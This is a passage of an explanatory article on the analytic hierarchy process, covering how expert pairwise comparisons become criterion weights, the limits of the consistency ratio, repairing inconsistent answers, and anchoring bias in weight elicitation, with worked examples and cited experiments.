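# Expert Judgement in Analytic Hierarchy Process Weights: Biases, Panel Size and When to Rely on It

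## How does the analytic hierarchy process turn expert judgement into weights?

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) is a method for making decisions that depend on several factors. It breaks a decision into a goal, the criteria that bear on the goal (such as cost or safety) and the options. Experts compare the criteria two at a time, and a short calculation turns their answers into weights. A weight is a criterion's share of influence on the result. The weights sum to 1, so a criterion with a weight of 0.5 has half the total influence. Much of the AHP literature calls weights "priorities".

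Thomas L. Saaty developed the method between 1971 and 1975 at the Wharton School in Philadelphia, according to *The Analytic Hierarchy Process* (R. W. Saaty, 1987). *Saaty 1977* (Wedley, 2017) describes Thomas Saaty's 1977 article, *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures*, as the first comprehensive publication of the ideas.

The method's uses have spread widely since. An early application concerned the Finnish parliament's choice between a nuclear power plant, a coal-fired plant and no big plant. Tavana, Soltanifar and Santos-Arteaga (2021) regard the method as reliable and rigorous. In *Analytical hierarchy process*, they cite work on landfill sites in Morocco, soil erosion in north-east India and fire risk in Iranian oak forests. Some of these uses rely on judgements about what people value, and others on judgements about what causes what. Whether anyone can check the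 weights depends on which kind of judgement they represent.

### Building the hierarchy and making the comparisons

An AHP study starts from a goal, and judgement first enters when someone decides which criteria belong under it. Saaty (1990), in *How to make a decision*, calls this perhaps the most creative task in the whole process. The later arithmetic cannot repair a bad choice, because a criterion that nobody listed gets no weight. Saaty (1999), in *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, writes that the choice of criteria is "at the mercy of the understanding of the decision-maker".

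The next step is to arrange the criteria in a hierarchy. In a simple case, the goal is at the top, the criteria are below it and the options are at the bottom, but criteria can also be split into sub-criteria, and those can be split again. One of Saaty's best-documented cases shows how much discretion the people building the hierarchy have. Westmoreland County Hospital in western Pennsylvania was worried about the cost of caring for terminally ill patients, and its planning association wanted to choose between three models of hospice care. Saaty's *How To Make A Decision* describes several hours of meetings with the association's representatives. The group built one hierarchy for benefits and another for costs. It left out risk because it assumed that risk was the same for every option. It also did not list patients separately in the cost hierarchy, reasoning that they and their families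 could count as part of the community.

None of these decisions was unreasonable, but another group could have made different ones. In Saaty's house-buying example, a family's eight criteria fell into three natural groups (economic, geographic and physical), but the family preferred to compare all eight directly.

The choice of experts is also a judgement, which published studies can easily leave undiscussed. In the hospice case, the answers came from members of the planning association. A panel of nurses, accountants or patients' relatives might have answered differently. When several experts take part, the analyst must also choose a rule for combining their answers.

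Next, the expert compares each pair of criteria, judging which is more important for the goal and how strongly. The expert chooses a verbal label for the strength, and each label has a number.

| Number | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal importance | Both criteria contribute equally to the goal |
| 3 | Moderate importance | Experience and judgement slightly favour one |
| 5 | Strong importance | Experience and judgement strongly favour one |
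| 7 | Very strong importance | One dominates, and practice has shown it |
| 9 | Extreme importance | The evidence for one is as strong as it could be |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | In between | A compromise between two neighbouring labels |

Each number expresses the more important item as a multiple of the less important one. If an expert finds safety moderately more important than cost, AHP records safety as three times as important. The analyst then enters the reciprocal, 1/3, for cost compared with safety, without asking the expert a second question. For items that are nearly tied, Saaty allows finer steps from 1.1 to 1.9.

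Saaty justifies a scale of this kind with psychophysics, the study of how sensation relates to physical stimuli. People notice an increase in a stimulus, such as a weight held in the hand, only when the stimulus grows by a roughly constant percentage. Equal steps in sensation therefore correspond to equal ratios in the stimulus, and Saaty numbers the steps 1, 2, 3 and so on. He stops at 9 because people can sort their responses into high, medium and low, and then divide each of those three the same way. Critics dispute whether "moderate" means three times as much.

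The number of questions grows quickly with the number of criteria. With n criteria there are n(n−1)/2 pairs to compare, which comes to 3 questions for three criteria, 28 for eight and 45 for ten. The options must also be compared under each criterion. In R. W. Saaty's example, a school-leaver chooses between five colleges on four criteria: location, ambience, reputation and academics. The criteria need 6 comparisons and the colleges need 10 under each criterion, so this fairly ordinary decision takes 46 separate judgements.

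### From answers to weights

The hospice group compared three criteria: benefits to the patient (A), to the institution (B) and to society (C). It judged A moderately more important than B (3), A strongly more important than C (5) and B moderately more important than C (3). These numbers go into a table called the pairwise comparison matrix, in which each entry shows how many times more important the row's criterion is than the column's.

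| | A | B | C | Geometric mean of the row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.466 | 0.637 |
| B | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.000 | 0.258 |
| C | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.405 | 0.105 |

The simplest way to get weights from the table is to take the geometric mean of each row, which is the nth root of the product of its n entries. For A, the product is 1 × 3 × 5 = 15, and its cube root is 2.466. The three means add up to 3.872, and dividing each by that total gives weights of 0.637, 0.258 and 0.105.

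A geometric mean suits the task because the entries are ratios. B is one third as important as A and three times as important as C, so these two answers should cancel out. They do in a geometric mean, which gives B a score of 1, whereas an ordinary average of the same row would give 1.44.

The weights cannot reproduce the expert's answers exactly because the answers contradict each other. If A is three times B and B is three times C, then A should be nine times C, but the expert said five. The weights are a compromise in which A is about 2.5 times B, B is about 2.5 times C and A is about 6.1 times C. (AHP summarises the size of such contradictions in a consistency ratio, which is 0.033 here.) Andrecut (2014), in *Decision Making via AHP*, shows that the geometric mean gives the weights that minimise the sum of (ln aᵢⱼ − ln wᵢ + ln wⱼ)² over all entries, where a is an answer and w is a weight.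 In other words, no other set of weights has ratios closer to the expert's answers when closeness is measured on a logarithmic scale.

Saaty's own method instead uses the principal eigenvector of the matrix. Each column of the table is already a full set of relative weights, with one criterion as the unit. If the expert's answers were perfectly consistent, all three columns would give the same shares. In the example, column A gives A a share of 0.65, but column B gives it 0.69 and column C gives it 0.56, so the method has to blend them. It finds the weights for which multiplying each column by its criterion's weight, adding the columns together and rescaling the total to 1 gives the same three weights again.

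Saaty set out another way to understand the eigenvector weights in 1990. A can outweigh C directly, and also indirectly by outweighing B, which outweighs C. Multiplying the matrix by itself adds up these two-step chains, and multiplying again adds up the three-step chains. In the example, the row totals of the original table give shares of 0.605, 0.291 and 0.103. After one multiplication the shares are 0.640, 0.257 and 0.103. After the second they are 0.637, 0.258 and 0.105, which are the eigenvector weights, and further multiplications don't change them to three decimal places.

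The geometric-mean method also gives these weights. It always agrees with the eigenvector method for three criteria, whatever the expert's answers, but the two can differ for four or more if the answers contradict each other. In the college example, the eigenvector gives ambience a weight of 0.491 and reputation 0.238, while geometric means of the same rows give 0.488 and 0.241.

Researchers have long argued over which formula to use, though a gap that small would rarely matter. Crawford and Williams (1985), in *The Analysis of Subjective Judgment Matrices*, found the geometric mean easier to compute and statistically preferable. Saaty replied to such proposals that computers had made ease of calculation irrelevant, and that only the eigenvector captures all the chains of dominance in an inconsistent table. Andrecut prefers the geometric mean when the contradictions are large. When they are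 small, the two formulas give nearly the same weights, which depend far more on the expert's answers than on the formula.

The last step is to rank the options. The experts score each option under each criterion, either by comparing the options in pairs, as they did with the criteria, or by rating them one at a time against a set standard. Saaty (1994), in *How to Make a Decision*, recommends rating for repetitive decisions with established norms, such as student admissions and salary raises, and pairwise comparison where no norms exist. AHP then multiplies each score by the weight of its criterion and adds up the results for each option.

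Suppose we use the weights from the example to compare two options, X and Y. X scores 0.6 on A, 0.3 on B and 0.5 on C, while Y scores 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5. The total for X is 0.637 × 0.6 + 0.258 × 0.3 + 0.105 × 0.5 = 0.512, against 0.488 for Y, so X wins. If the scores stayed the same but the weights were equal, Y would win by 0.533 to 0.467.

The same thing happens in the published cases. Swarthmore College beat Northwestern University on reputation and academics, but Northwestern was far ahead on ambience, which the student cared about most. Northwestern came first overall, with 0.387 to Swarthmore's 0.270. In the 1990 house example, the family bought House A, although it had the worst financing of the three houses and financing had the largest weight. *On the Measurement of Intangibles* (Saaty, 2013) presented the example again as a hypothetical case with somewhat different figures, and in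 that version House B came first.

### Why Saaty asks for pairs

Asking each expert for the weights directly, for instance by having them divide 100 points among the criteria, would be quicker, but Saaty preferred pairwise comparisons for two main reasons.

One reason for comparing items in pairs is psychological. In the 1990 paper, Saaty argues that the most effective way to concentrate judgement is to compare two items on a single property, without thinking about any other property or item. A person who divides 100 points among eight criteria has to keep all eight in mind. Saaty cites the psychologist George Miller's finding that people can handle only about seven things at once, and he advises against comparing larger sets. He also holds that everyone has a talent for comparing. Reputation and comfort have no unit of measurement, so an expert can't read a rating off a scale, but most people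 can say which of two colleges has the better reputation and roughly by how much.

The other reason is redundancy. Seven well-chosen comparisons would be enough to fix the weights of eight criteria, because the rest would follow by multiplication, but experts using AHP normally make all 28. In 1977 Saaty counted this as an advantage over direct estimates because the extra answers add information, which reduces the effect of any one careless answer, and make it possible to check whether the expert's answers are consistent. A single set of directly assigned points can't be checked this way because it contains no answers that could conflict.

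The psychological argument is plausible, but it takes experiments to show that comparing pairs leads people to more accurate weights. The argument from redundancy is sound but limited. Extra answers help to average out errors that vary from one pair to the next, but they don't correct a bias that affects all the answers, such as a safety engineer's habit of overrating safety in every comparison. They also take effort. Tavana and colleagues conclude that experts are more motivated and attentive when a method requires fewer comparisons, which suggests that tired or hurried answers may cancel some of the benefit AHP gets from additional questions.

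### Preference weights and predictive weights

Whether a weight is accurate depends on what it measures. In the 1994 article, Saaty notes that people make three general types of judgement, about importance, preference or likelihood, and AHP accepts them all. The important distinction for judging how far to trust the result is between preference weights, which represent what somebody values, and predictive weights, which estimate how something works.

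The hospice case gives an example of a preference weight. The planning group gave benefits to the patient a weight of 0.64, benefits to the institution 0.26 and benefits to society 0.11 (the figures are rounded). No measurement could show that 0.64 is correct, because there is no true value outside the group for the weight to match. A group that gave patients 0.40 would have wanted a different kind of hospice without making any factual mistake. Preference weights can still be poor if the group misreports its wishes, its members haven't thought the matter through, or the wrong people take part. These problems concern how well the weights express what the group cares about, or who should decide.

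Now suppose that geologists use AHP to rank the causes of landslides in a valley. They compare the steepness of the slope (A), rainfall (B) and rock type (C), and give the same three answers, 3, 5 and 3, so steepness gets a weight of 0.637. This time the weight is an estimate of how strongly steepness bears on where landslides happen, and it can be shown to be wrong. The geologists can use their weights to score every hillside for danger, then compare the scores with where landslides have occurred. If a map with quite different weights, say 0.2 for steepness and 0.6 for rainfall, identifies the failed slopes much better, then the geologists' weights were worse, even if the geologists were experienced and firmly agreed with each other.

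The calculation is the same in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from the weights which kind they are. The wording of the scale does not help much either, since "importance" fits both readings. The reader has to go back to the question the experts were answering and ask whether any observation could count against their answer.

Saaty tried the method on questions with known answers, such as the relative wealth of seven nations in the 1977 paper. A good result on such a test is evidence that people can judge measurable quantities by comparing them in pairs, which is encouraging for the geologists, but it doesn't tell us whether patients should count for 0.64 of a hospital's decision.

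Many real hierarchies contain both value judgements and predictions. In the Finnish power-plant decision, members of parliament had to decide, according to their values, how much the national economy should count against health, safety and the environment. But the hierarchy also contained, one level from the bottom, a sub-criterion for accidents and long-term risks, and comparing a nuclear plant with a coal-fired plant on that sub-criterion requires a prediction. The weighted sum multiplies the numbers from the value judgements by those from the predictions to give each plant a single score. If the score later looks wrong, it matters which part was at fault, because engineers can correct a bad estimate of accident risk with better data, while a dispute about the economy and public health needs a political answer.

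## Does a good consistency score show that the judgements are good?

In AHP, an expert answers more questions than are needed to fix the weights, so the answers can contradict each other. The consistency ratio (CR) measures how inconsistent they are, and analysts usually accept a set of answers if its CR is below 0.10. CR depends only on how one expert's answers fit together, so a pass does not show that the weights are right. People may still treat it as evidence that they are, particularly for preference weights, which nobody can compare with a true value.

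### How the consistency ratio works

An expert's answers are consistent if, for any three criteria A, B and C, the answer for A against C equals the answer for A against B times the answer for B against C. The hospice group's answers of 3, 3 and 5 are inconsistent because the first two imply that the third should be 9.

Saaty measures the contradiction in the whole table with the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, which is what the weighted columns of the eigenvector method add up to before rescaling. With n criteria it is exactly n if the answers are consistent, and larger if they are not. For the hospice table it is 3.039. The consistency index (CI) is

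CI = (λmax − n) / (n − 1),

where λmax is the largest eigenvalue. Here that comes to about 0.019.

A CI means little by itself, so Saaty compared it with the average CI of matrices with random entries, which he called the random index (RI). The RI is 0.58 for three criteria, 0.90 for four, 1.12 for five and 1.45 for nine. CR is CI divided by RI, so the hospice group's CR is 0.019/0.58, or 0.033, which means its answers are about 3% as inconsistent as random ones. The 0.10 limit does not follow from the mathematics, and Ishizaka and Antoniades, in *Are inconsistent decision better?*, report the criticism that it is arbitrary.

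### How much contradiction passes

Suppose an expert gives the hospice group's first two answers, 3 for A against B and 3 for B against C, and we vary only the third.

| Answer for A against C | CR | Below 0.10? | Weights of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (the implied value) | 0 | Yes | 0.692, 0.231, 0.077 |
| 5 | 0.033 | Yes | 0.637, 0.258, 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.063 | Yes | 0.614, 0.268, 0.117 |
| 3 | 0.117 | No | 0.584, 0.281, 0.135 |

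An answer of 4 passes, although it is less than half of what the other two answers imply. In general, the answers for three criteria pass as long as the third is within a factor of about 2.8 of the value implied by the other two. Ishizaka and Siraj (2020), in *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks*, found a similar tolerance for inconsistency in larger tables. They generated random first answers by computer and let the later ones differ from the implied values by a set percentage. CR tended to stay below 0.10 until the difference reached about 63% with three items and 55% with nine.

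An expert who wavers between 3 and 4 for A against C will fail or pass depending on which number comes out. Rutka and Smarzewski (2026), in *Inconsistency in the analytic hierarchy process under data uncertainties*, study this kind of uncertainty by treating the answers as random draws and working out the chance that their inconsistency stays under a given limit. They use a different measure, Koczkodaj's index. For three criteria, this index takes the direct answer and the implied one, divides the smaller by the larger and subtracts the result from 1. The hospice group scores 1 − 5/9 = 0.44. If each entry of the table is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the chance of an index no greater than ε is

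ε + ((1 − ε)/2) × ln(1 − ε).

With three criteria, each value of this index corresponds to one CR, and a CR of 0.10 corresponds to an index of about 0.64. At that threshold, the formula gives a 45% chance of passing. Because entries between 0 and 1 fix the order of the criteria, only the strengths are random. A person who knew the order but made up the strengths would therefore pass nearly half the time.

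Even a person who knew nothing about the subject would often pass the consistency test by avoiding strong answers. In *Ranking stability under uniform preference intensification in pairwise comparison matrices*, Calvo and Mazurek (2026) filled tables at random, making each pair either a tie or a preference one way or the other. They first set every preference to a mild 2. Of 5,000 such tables with five items, 59.5% had a CR below 0.10. With nine items, 72.5% did. The CR is low for these tables because it compares their contradictions with those in Saaty's random matrices, which include answers as strong as 9.

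An honest expert can also exceed the limit. *Consistency of decision-maker in pairwise-comparisons* points out that the scale from 1 to 9 makes full consistency impossible in quite simple cases. If A is five times B, and B is five times C, then A is 25 times C, but the highest possible answer is 9. An expert who answers 5, 5 and 9 gets a CR of 0.101.

With four or more criteria, CR summarises the whole table, so it can be low even when one part of the table contains a bad contradiction. Ishizaka and Siraj give an example with five options and a CR of 0.07. The decision-maker prefers b to a by a factor of 2 and rates b and e as equal, which implies that e should beat a, but also prefers a to e by a factor of 4. The eigenvector method then ranks a above b (0.341 to 0.313), contradicting the decision-maker's direct comparison of the two. Removing e puts b back above a.

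### Consistent and wrong

A second expert might think B is twice as important as A, C twice as important as B, and C four times as important as A. These answers are perfectly consistent, so CR is 0. The weights for A, B and C are 0.143, 0.286 and 0.571, which reverses the hospice group's ranking of the criteria. With these weights, option Y from the earlier example beats option X by 0.543 to 0.457, whereas the hospice group's weights favoured X.

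The two sides want different things if the weights are preferences. But if the weights are geologists' estimates of what causes landslides, at least one side is badly mistaken about the valley, and we can't tell which by comparing a CR of 0.033 with a CR of 0.

Any list of weights, however foolish, produces a perfectly consistent table if we fill each cell by dividing one weight by another. An expert who chooses the weights first and calculates the comparisons from them will get a CR of 0, as will a spreadsheet or a language model that does the same. So will an expert who answers "equal" to every question to finish early.

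CR is also completely insensitive to one kind of bias. Suppose C is safety, and a safety engineer who would otherwise have given the hospice group's answers rates it at twice its proper strength in every comparison. The answer for B against C falls from 3 to 1.5, and the answer for A against C from 5 to 2.5. The implied value for A against C falls by the same factor, from 9 to 4.5, so the mismatch is as large as before and CR is still 0.033. But the weight of safety has risen from 0.105 to 0.190. If all the members of a panel trained in the same field and share the bias, they will also agree with each other. (Averaging the answers of several experts usually lowers the CR too, without making any of them better informed.)

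A high CR is therefore a useful warning that an expert may have been careless, misread the scale or reversed an answer, or that the scale was too short to express the expert's view. A low CR makes some of these problems less likely, but it is hardly evidence that the expert knows the subject.

A good consistency score also does not guarantee a stable ranking. Calvo and Mazurek tested what happens when they strengthen all of an expert's preferences together, by raising every entry to the same power, without changing the direction of any. In one example, they took six items from a NASA exercise on equipment for a planned space station in lunar orbit. Counting every preference as 2, as NASA had, gives a CR of 0.08. When they counted every preference as 6 instead, the third and fourth items changed places. Among their random tables with a CR below 0.10, strengthening the preferences changed the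 eigenvector ranking in none of those with three items, 26.5% of those with five and 94.2% of those with nine. The winner changed less often, in 6.8% of all tables with five items and 15.5% with nine.

These percentages probably overstate the problem for real experts, whose answers are more orderly than random ones, and the two NASA items already had nearly equal weights (0.163 and 0.161). Still, the geometric mean avoids the problem, because raising every answer to a power raises every row's mean to the same power and does not change their order. This seems a better reason for choosing it than the small differences in weights that the two formulas usually produce.

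### How inconsistent people are

Inconsistency is common even among people who know the method. Mazurek and Perzina (2017), in *On the Inconsistency of Pairwise Comparisons*, asked people familiar with AHP to compare three to seven objects, without telling them the purpose of the study. Only 3% of the tables were fully consistent, and 36% had a CR above 0.10. The number of objects made no difference to CR. Mazurek and Perzina think this may be because the redundant comparisons offset inconsistent ones.

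A larger experiment found that the number of items did matter. Bozóki, Dezső and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of pairwise comparison matrices*, tested 227 business and economics students in Budapest. Each student completed two comparison tables, one on how much they liked various summer houses and the other on the areas of countries on an imaginary map. Some groups compared four items, some six and some eight. The average CRs were as follows.

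| Number of items | Summer houses | Countries on a map |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.091 | 0.007 |
| 6 | 0.103 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.126 | 0.014 |

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. For the houses, the average rose by only about 0.01 between four and six items. The bigger increase came at eight, which is beyond the range Mazurek and Perzina tested. Their participants also already knew AHP.

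The type of problem mattered far more than the size. CR was roughly ten times higher for the houses, where the students stated preferences, than for the countries, where they estimated sizes they could see. Part of the gap may come from the numbers the students used. They could call one country 1.3 times as large as another, so if the countries were close in size, all their answers would have been near 1, which keeps CR low. But the result suggests that people contradict themselves most over preferences, where no outside measurement can show which answer was wrong.

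Bozóki and colleagues also varied the order of the questions. One group compared the first item with each of the others in turn, then the second, and so on. Another answered in random order, and a third in an order that kept questions about the same item as far apart as possible. The order had no detectable effect on the final CR, but it could still have changed the weights.

Inconsistency built up steadily as the students worked through the questions, with no sign that attention suddenly collapsed near the end. With six houses, the first five answers could not conflict. In the random-order group, CR then rose to about 0.05 after ten answers and 0.095 after all fifteen. After ten answers, the house that eventually came first was already leading for 83% of the students, so the last five answers did change some results. For the countries, the figure was 99%.

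The form of the answer may also affect consistency. In *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, Cavallo, Ishizaka and colleagues had 120 architecture students compare universities, with 30 students using each of four kinds of answer. Those who stated their preferences as differences were less consistent than those who gave ratios or degrees of preference between 0 and 1. This somewhat supports Saaty's decision to ask for ratios.

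Of the 454 tables in the Budapest experiment, 38 contained at least one circle, in which a student put A above B, B above C and C above A. Thirty of the 38 came from students comparing eight items, and 34 concerned the houses. Ten of the 38 had a CR below the usual limit of 0.10, so an analyst who relied on that limit would have accepted them without noticing that the student had given no coherent order for some of the items.

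### Revising and repairing the answers

When CR is too high, the analyst can ask the expert to reconsider or have software adjust the numbers. Either way, someone has to decide which answer is at fault. One method, also due to Saaty, compares each answer with the ratio of the final weights and picks the one that is furthest off. In the hospice table, every answer is off by the same factor, 1.22. This always happens with three criteria, so the analyst can't tell from the numbers which answer is at fault.

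Yet the choice can decide the result. We can make the hospice group perfectly consistent by changing any one of its three answers.

| Answer changed | New weights of A, B and C | Result for options X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| A against C, from 5 to 9 | 0.692, 0.231, 0.077 | X wins, 0.523 to 0.477 |
| B against C, from 3 to 1.67 | 0.652, 0.217, 0.130 | X wins, 0.522 to 0.478 |
| A against B, from 3 to 1.67 | 0.556, 0.333, 0.111 | Y wins, 0.511 to 0.489 |

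All three tables have a CR of 0, and only the group can say which of them, if any, describes its view.

With more criteria, one answer may stand out because it contradicts several others, but this does not seem to be the usual case. Bozóki and colleagues could make only 47 of their tables consistent by changing at most two answers, and five of those were already consistent. For most of the students, the contradictions were spread across the table.

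Still, one simulation supports automatic repair. Hurley and Finan (1997) simulated a decision-maker who had true preferences but reported each one with a random error. Changing the answers slightly to lower CR brought the results closer to the true preferences on average, even when CR was already below 0.10. This is plausible if the errors are unbiased, because the answers that fit badly with the rest are then likely to have the largest errors. The simulation did not test whether people's errors are unbiased.

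Experiments with people have been less favourable. In *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, Linares (2009) had 18 graduate students compare five compact cars, then used an algorithm to remove the inconsistencies and produce a new ranking. According to Cavallo and colleagues, most of the students said that the new ranking did not represent their preferences better. The sample was small, and because the rankings concerned preferences, they could be judged only by the students' own opinion.

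Ishizaka and Antoniades repeated the test with 62 participants, who compared ways of travelling to Gatwick airport. They also added a task with a known answer, in which participants compared five cities by how close they are to Portsmouth. For each task, the software calculated weights from the original answers and from an automatically repaired version. If CR was above 0.10, it also showed participants their answers one at a time, starting with the most inconsistent, and let them revise each one until CR fell below the limit or they had considered every answer.

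For the cities, the automatic repair made the weights worse. The average error across the five cities was 0.047 for the original weights, 0.045 after the participants revised their own answers and 0.070 after the automatic repair. The participants had already made the weights too equal, and the repair made them more so. Southampton, the nearest city, should have had a weight of 0.471, but its weight was 0.423 before the repair and 0.338 after it. The repair also raised the weight of Edinburgh, the furthest city, from 0.046 to 0.068, when it should have been 0.022. These errors lean in one direction, unlike those in Hurley and Finan's simulation. The two studies also used different repair methods, so the comparison is not exact.

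The participants' own revisions made little difference to accuracy. The averages somewhat understate the effect, since only 34 of the 62 participants improved their CR on this task. Antoniades and Ishizaka (2014), in *Experimental evaluation of the effectiveness of an interactive inconsistency correction*, found that among the first 31 participants, the original weights were closest to the truth for 20, the revised weights for 9 and the repaired weights for 2. But 13 of the 31 had revised nothing, so their original and revised weights were the same. It seems fair to conclude that revision did not noticeably help, but not that it did harm.

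In the travel task, Ishizaka and Antoniades showed participants the three rankings without saying how they had calculated them, and asked which one represented their preferences. Thirteen chose the revised ranking, 14 the repaired one and 12 the original, which is what we would expect if they had chosen at random. This doesn't fit well with Linares's finding. It may also mean that people's preferences are too vague for them to distinguish between such sets of weights, in which case the third decimal place of a preference weight means very little.

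Ishizaka and Siraj propose checking the answers as the expert enters them. Their program accepts any answer that brings in a new item, since such an answer can't conflict with earlier ones. It compares every other answer with the value implied by the earlier ones. Suppose an expert has rated the first item twice as important as the second and six times as important as the third. The second should then be three times as important as the third. If the expert enters 5 instead and the program allows a deviation of 20%, it reports the conflict. The expert must then lower the 5 or change an earlier answer, for instance by rating the first item eight times as important as the third.

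This catches a slip while the expert still remembers the reasons for the answer. But Ishizaka and Siraj tested their program only on simulated tables. They warn that people prompted to revise their answers at the end may change one under pressure from the software and get a ranking they don't want. The same pressure could arise during entry, when the program requires a change and displays a number that would remove the conflict.

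### When a contradiction is worth removing

The usual defence of consistency checks is that coherent answers are a sign of a competent and attentive expert. Brunelli and Fedrizzi (2013), in *Axiomatic properties of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*, write that a person whose answers are very contradictory probably can't discriminate between the items. Cheng and Li (2003), in *Utility of consistency measure in the analytic hierarchy process*, provide some evidence for this view. In their study of information in construction supply chains, AHP answers with an acceptable CR agreed with the results of a simple rating method, and they concluded that such answers are reliable. The answers were reliable in the sense that two ways of asking gave similar results, but both results could still be wrong.

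Rutka and Smarzewski hold that experts should revise tables that are not consistent enough, or that the analyst should exclude those tables. Exclusion seems risky when an expert can fail the CR check because the scale stops at 9, and another can pass it by ticking mild answers at random.

Carpitella, Kratochvíl and Pištěk (2024), in *Multi-criteria decision making beyond consistency*, raise the opposite objection, that the rule may force decision-makers to "artificially adjust their preferences" to suit the mathematics. They describe a case in which circular preferences are not a mistake. A fund manager prefers whichever of two investments is more likely to give the higher return. Investment D returns 9% with a probability of one third and otherwise nothing. E loses 1% with a probability of one third and otherwise returns 5%. F always returns 3%. D beats E with a probability of 5/9, E beats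 F with a probability of 2/3, and F beats D with a probability of 2/3. The manager therefore prefers D to E, E to F and F to D, despite applying the same criterion each time.

This may not be a sensible way to invest, but the manager's answers are sincere, and revising them to remove the circle would misreport the manager's preferences. AHP is then the wrong method for the problem, because no set of weights can represent a circular preference.

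The objection is much weaker for predictive weights. If steepness, rainfall and rock type each have a definite share of influence on landslides, at least one of the answers 3, 3 and 5 must be wrong, though perhaps only slightly, whatever the geologists believe. That gives them a reason to go back to the data on rainfall or rock type. For preference weights, it is better to ask why the person gave inconsistent answers, because the cause might be a slip, an unsettled opinion or a real preference that AHP cannot represent.

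In both cases, Bozóki and colleagues seem right that nobody should apply a correction without the decision-maker's approval. Analysts would also do well to publish the first answers beside the revised ones, so that readers can see whether lowering the CR changed the decision.

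## Do the starting point, order and wording of the questions change the weights?

The questionnaire can bias all of an expert's answers in the same direction without raising the consistency ratio. The expert may answer differently depending on which number the analyst mentions first, which pair comes first or how the analyst words a criterion. Experiments with other weighting methods show fairly clearly that starting values matter. For AHP itself, there is good evidence that wording matters but little evidence on order.

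### How anchoring works

Anchoring bias is the tendency of judgements to stay too close to a starting value. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune to give people either 10 or 65, then asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people given 10 and 45% among those given 65, although everyone could see that the number came from a wheel.

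Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, describe two main explanations for anchoring. One is insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor and move away from it only until they reach a value that seems plausible. Someone who finds any value from 25% to 45% plausible will stop at 25% when starting below that range and at 45% when starting above it.

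The other explanation is selective recall. People ask themselves whether the anchor could be right, which brings to mind evidence that fits it. Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack asked people whether the average new car cost more or less than either 20,000 or 40,000 German marks. Expensive makes such as BMW came to mind faster than cheaper ones after the higher figure, and the reverse happened after the lower one.

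Adjustment seems to explain anchoring best when people supply their own starting value, while selective recall seems to explain it best when someone else does. For example, if an analyst mentions that rainfall is usually five times as important as rock type, a geologist may start thinking of landslides that followed storms. Asking the geologist to try harder won't necessarily bring to mind the landslides that had other causes.

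### Starting from 10 or from 100

Most research on anchoring in weights concerns two rating methods with opposite starting points. In SMART, the expert ranks the criteria, gives the least important one 10 points and scores the others upwards from there. In swing weighting, the expert imagines an option that is at its worst on every criterion and picks the criterion they would most like to improve to its best level. The expert gives that criterion 100 points and scores the others downwards from there. In both methods, each criterion's weight is its score divided by the total.

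Rezaei and colleagues give an example of one person using both methods on four criteria.

| Criterion | SMART score | SMART weight | Swing score | Swing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.07 | 50 | 0.17 |
| B | 20 | 0.15 | 70 | 0.23 |
| C | 35 | 0.26 | 80 | 0.27 |
| D | 70 | 0.52 | 100 | 0.33 |

The criteria rank in the same order in both methods, but D is seven times as important as A in SMART and only twice as important in swing weighting. In each method the person stayed fairly close to the starting number, and this was enough to change the top weight from 0.52 in SMART to 0.33 in swing weighting.

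The example is invented, and the average effect in their experiment was smaller. In the experiment, 146 university students in Tehran weighted four criteria for choosing between a bus, a rapid-transit bus, a taxi and the metro. Nearly all studied management or industrial engineering, and all were familiar with multi-criteria methods. Each student used every method, in random order. Among the 108 who named the same most and least important criteria in SMART and swing weighting, the weight of the top criterion averaged 0.420 in SMART and 0.362 in swing weighting, while the weight of the bottom criterion averaged 0.068 in SMART and 0.128 in swing weighting. These gaps are large compared with how much the students differed from one another, at about 0.9 and 1.1 standard deviations of the individual differences.

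The starting number may not explain the whole gap, because people also answer different questions in the two methods. In SMART they judge how important each attribute is, while in swing weighting they judge the value of moving from its worst level to its best. Someone could reasonably give cost a high weight in SMART because it matters in general, but a low weight in swing weighting because the fares being compared hardly differ.

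These weights are also preferences, so the experiment can't show which method came closer to the truth. Rezaei (2020), in *Anchoring bias in eliciting attribute weights and values in multi-attribute decision-making*, avoided this problem by having university students estimate quantities that were shown graphically and whose true values he knew. SMART again spread the weights more widely than swing weighting, giving the largest item 0.024 more on average and the smallest 0.022 less. But both methods gave the small items too much weight and the large ones too little, as we would expect if people moved too little from 10 in one method and from 100 in the other. The differences between the methods were less than half as large as in the Tehran experiment, and people's accuracy in this kind of task depends partly on how the graph presents the quantities.

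### Suggested values and reference criteria

*Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2025) reports a cleaner test, in which the groups differed only in the starting value. The test concerned the scores of options, not the weights. The 320 participants, recruited online in six European countries, were asked to imagine renting a flat for between 700 and 1,500 euros a month. Each had to find the rent at which a drop from 1,500 euros to that rent was worth as much as a further drop to 700. This midpoint shows how the person values different rents.

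Before participants answered, one group considered 860 and then 1,020 euros as possible midpoints, and another considered 1,340 and then 1,180. The first group's average midpoint was 42% of the way up the range and the second group's was 49%, a gap of about 56 euros if the range is the full 800 euros. Cohen's d was 0.59, which is usually called a medium effect. For commuting distance, the midpoints were 40% and 45%, with a Cohen's d of 0.42.

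The method's consistency check is unlikely to detect the effect of the starting value, because the later answers build on the midpoint and shift with it. A participant's answers can be consistent with each other under either starting value and still differ between the two.

An anchor can also enter without anyone suggesting a number. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, studied a method that gets weights from trade-offs between imaginary options. Participants compared flats on rent, commuting distance and distance to a shopping centre. One of them, for whom rent mattered most and the shops least, gave three answers:

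- Cutting the commute from 15 km to 5 km was worth as much as cutting the rent from 1,500 to 1,000 euros.
- Having the shops 100 metres away instead of 500 was worth as much as cutting the rent from 1,500 to 1,200 euros.
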